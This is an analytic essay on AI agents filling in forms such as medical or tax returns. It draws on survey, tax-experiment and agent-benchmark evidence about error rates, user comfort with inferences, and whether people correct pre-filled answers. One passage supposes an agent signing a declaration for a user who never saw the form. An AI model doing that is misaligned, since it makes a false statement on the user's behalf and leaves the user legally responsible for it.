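Developers could measure these rates in a validation subsample of users. One user can't provide enough data, because even if an agent gets 20 out of 20 answers right, its true error rate could be as high as about 14%. Combining data from many users provides enough, but the combined rate may understate the error rate for someone with an unusual medical history.

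### Signed declarations

Some forms require the user to declare that the answers are true. Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance*, point out that taxpayers are legally responsible for filing a correct return even if the tax authority filled in the wrong figure. They would face any audit or penalty. A user who signs a form completed by an agent may likewise be responsible for the agent's errors.

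An agent can prepare a form, but the user has to read and sign it, even if the agent's error rate is very low. People who sign "I have checked these answers" are describing something they did. If the agent signs for a user who has never seen the form, that statement is false even if every answer is correct.

### How people feel about inferences and questions

An inference can cause problems even when it is correct. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues rated 215 conclusions about themselves and considered 166 of them (77%) accurate. They were mostly comfortable with the conclusions, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants felt uncomfortable about at least one. They also did not think it useful for the system to know 23 of the 166 conclusions they rated accurate. An agent filling in a form could therefore include a correct fact that the user would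 have left out.

People's comfort also depended on who would use the information. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve future conversations, but only 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for them. The second case is closer to sending an inferred answer to a clinic, although about half the participants did not clearly distinguish such tools from advertisers. Some wanted to approve each action, but Monteiro and colleagues warn that asking for permission every time could become an unreasonable burden.

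The participants were American, mostly young and very familiar with AI. They chose half of the conclusions themselves, and the tool selected the other half for being sensitive, so the 77% is not an accuracy rate for inferences in general.

How much a question bothers people also varies. *Why Bother Me Again* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether agents can learn when a user wants them to ask, seek confirmation or go ahead. It used four simulated users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with names and places changed. Each user had 14 preferences about how an agent should behave, which could differ between work and personal life. Over 99 sessions, the users revealed these preferences only by reacting to what the agent did.

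Agents with no memory of those sessions chose the preferred behavior 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. A memory system that kept a running file of notes raised this to 59.2%, while three systems that searched past conversations made almost no difference. Agents did worst on preferences about how to request information and handle several topics. Agents with the running file also sometimes applied a work preference to personal life, or the reverse.

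When Li and colleagues told agents what the user preferred, the agents chose the right setting at least 96% of the time for every user and model. So it may be better to let users set their preferences than to expect agents to infer them. LookOut already let users choose the probabilities at which it would ask or act. But agents didn't always follow the right setting after choosing it. Even when they knew that a user liked to be asked for information step by step, they often asked too little and relied on assumptions.

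In a test using four television characters, the agents mostly failed to adapt to different users. The test can't show how many real people would welcome more questions.

### Whether people correct pre-filled answers

An agent can ask fewer questions by filling in its best answers for the user to confirm. This works only if people notice mistakes, and survey evidence suggests that many don't.

Panel surveys often remind people of their last answer before asking what has changed, a method called dependent interviewing. In the German survey, interviewers wrongly told people that they had reported receiving a welfare benefit at the time of the previous interview, and asked how long it had continued. Eggs and Jäckle used government records to identify 280 households for which the statement was false. Only 35.7% corrected it, and the rest went along with it. They also cite an American survey in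 which only about a third of 610 people corrected a similar mistake, though there were no records to show who was right.

People with complicated histories were the most likely to accept the false statement. Among those whose benefit had ended one to three months before the earlier interview, 80.4% accepted it, compared with 48.2% of those whose benefit had ended at least 14 months before. Signs of low motivation, such as giving many rounded answers, made no clear difference. Eggs and Jäckle therefore think most people were struggling to remember rather than lazy. Interviewers did not directly ask whether the statement was correct, so people might catch more mistakes if an agent asked them to check.

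Fonseca and Grimshaw tested pre-filled forms in an online experiment with 554 British workers, who completed a tax return for an invented person whose income they could see. Pre-filling the correct self-employment income raised the share who reported it correctly from 75% to 99%. But when the pre-filled figure was too high, 28 people left it unchanged, even though this reduced their pay for the experiment and the correct figures were available. When the figure was too low, 27 of the 43 people who declared too little tax had left it unchanged. Some of them may have noticed the mistake and chosen not to correct it, since it increased their pay.

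Missing items can cause similar problems. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* found that when a pre-filled return left out undocumented income such as cash tips, people reported less accurately than on a return they completed themselves. Including an estimate of that income made their reporting more accurate. A medicines list copied from a pharmacy could likewise discourage people from adding what they bought elsewhere, so the agent should ask about those medicines separately.

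To compare confirmation with an open question, suppose confirming an answer takes six seconds and people catch 35.7% of errors, as in the German survey. An open question still takes half a minute and always gets the right answer. The table shows the average minutes lost when an inferred "no" is wrong 14.5% of the time.

| Cost of an error | Enter "no" without asking | Ask the user to confirm "no" | Ask an open question |
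|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 3 minutes | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 30 minutes | 4.35 | 2.90 | 0.50 |

Under these assumptions, confirmation is the best choice only for errors that waste roughly two to four minutes. It would be useful more often if people were better at spotting mistakes, as they might be with a date of birth.

The design of the check matters too. In one version of the tax experiment, people had to tick a box before they could change the pre-filled figure, and fewer of them completed the return correctly. A message saying that most people in their position declared more, and that low figures were more likely to lead to an audit, improved accuracy when it appeared only after someone entered a low figure. It had no clear effect when it was always on the screen. The mention of audits may explain part of the improvement, and an agent could not threaten an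 audit.

This suggests that an agent should not put the same warning on every field. It could label only the answers it inferred and say where each came from, such as "three drinks, estimated from a typical week". Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study used the chat messages behind each conclusion to work out what had gone wrong and decide what to correct. But the study did not measure whether seeing the source helped people catch more errors, and the tax experiment did not test such labels.

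An agent can also let the user answer before showing what it has found. Survey researchers call this reactive dependent interviewing, and *The Effects of Dependent Interviewing on Responses to Questions on Income Sources* compares it experimentally with reminding respondents before they answer. For medicines, an agent could ask what the user takes and then mention anything in the pharmacy record that the user left out. When asking about today's pain, it should show an empty box, because a user who sees last month's score may simply accept it.
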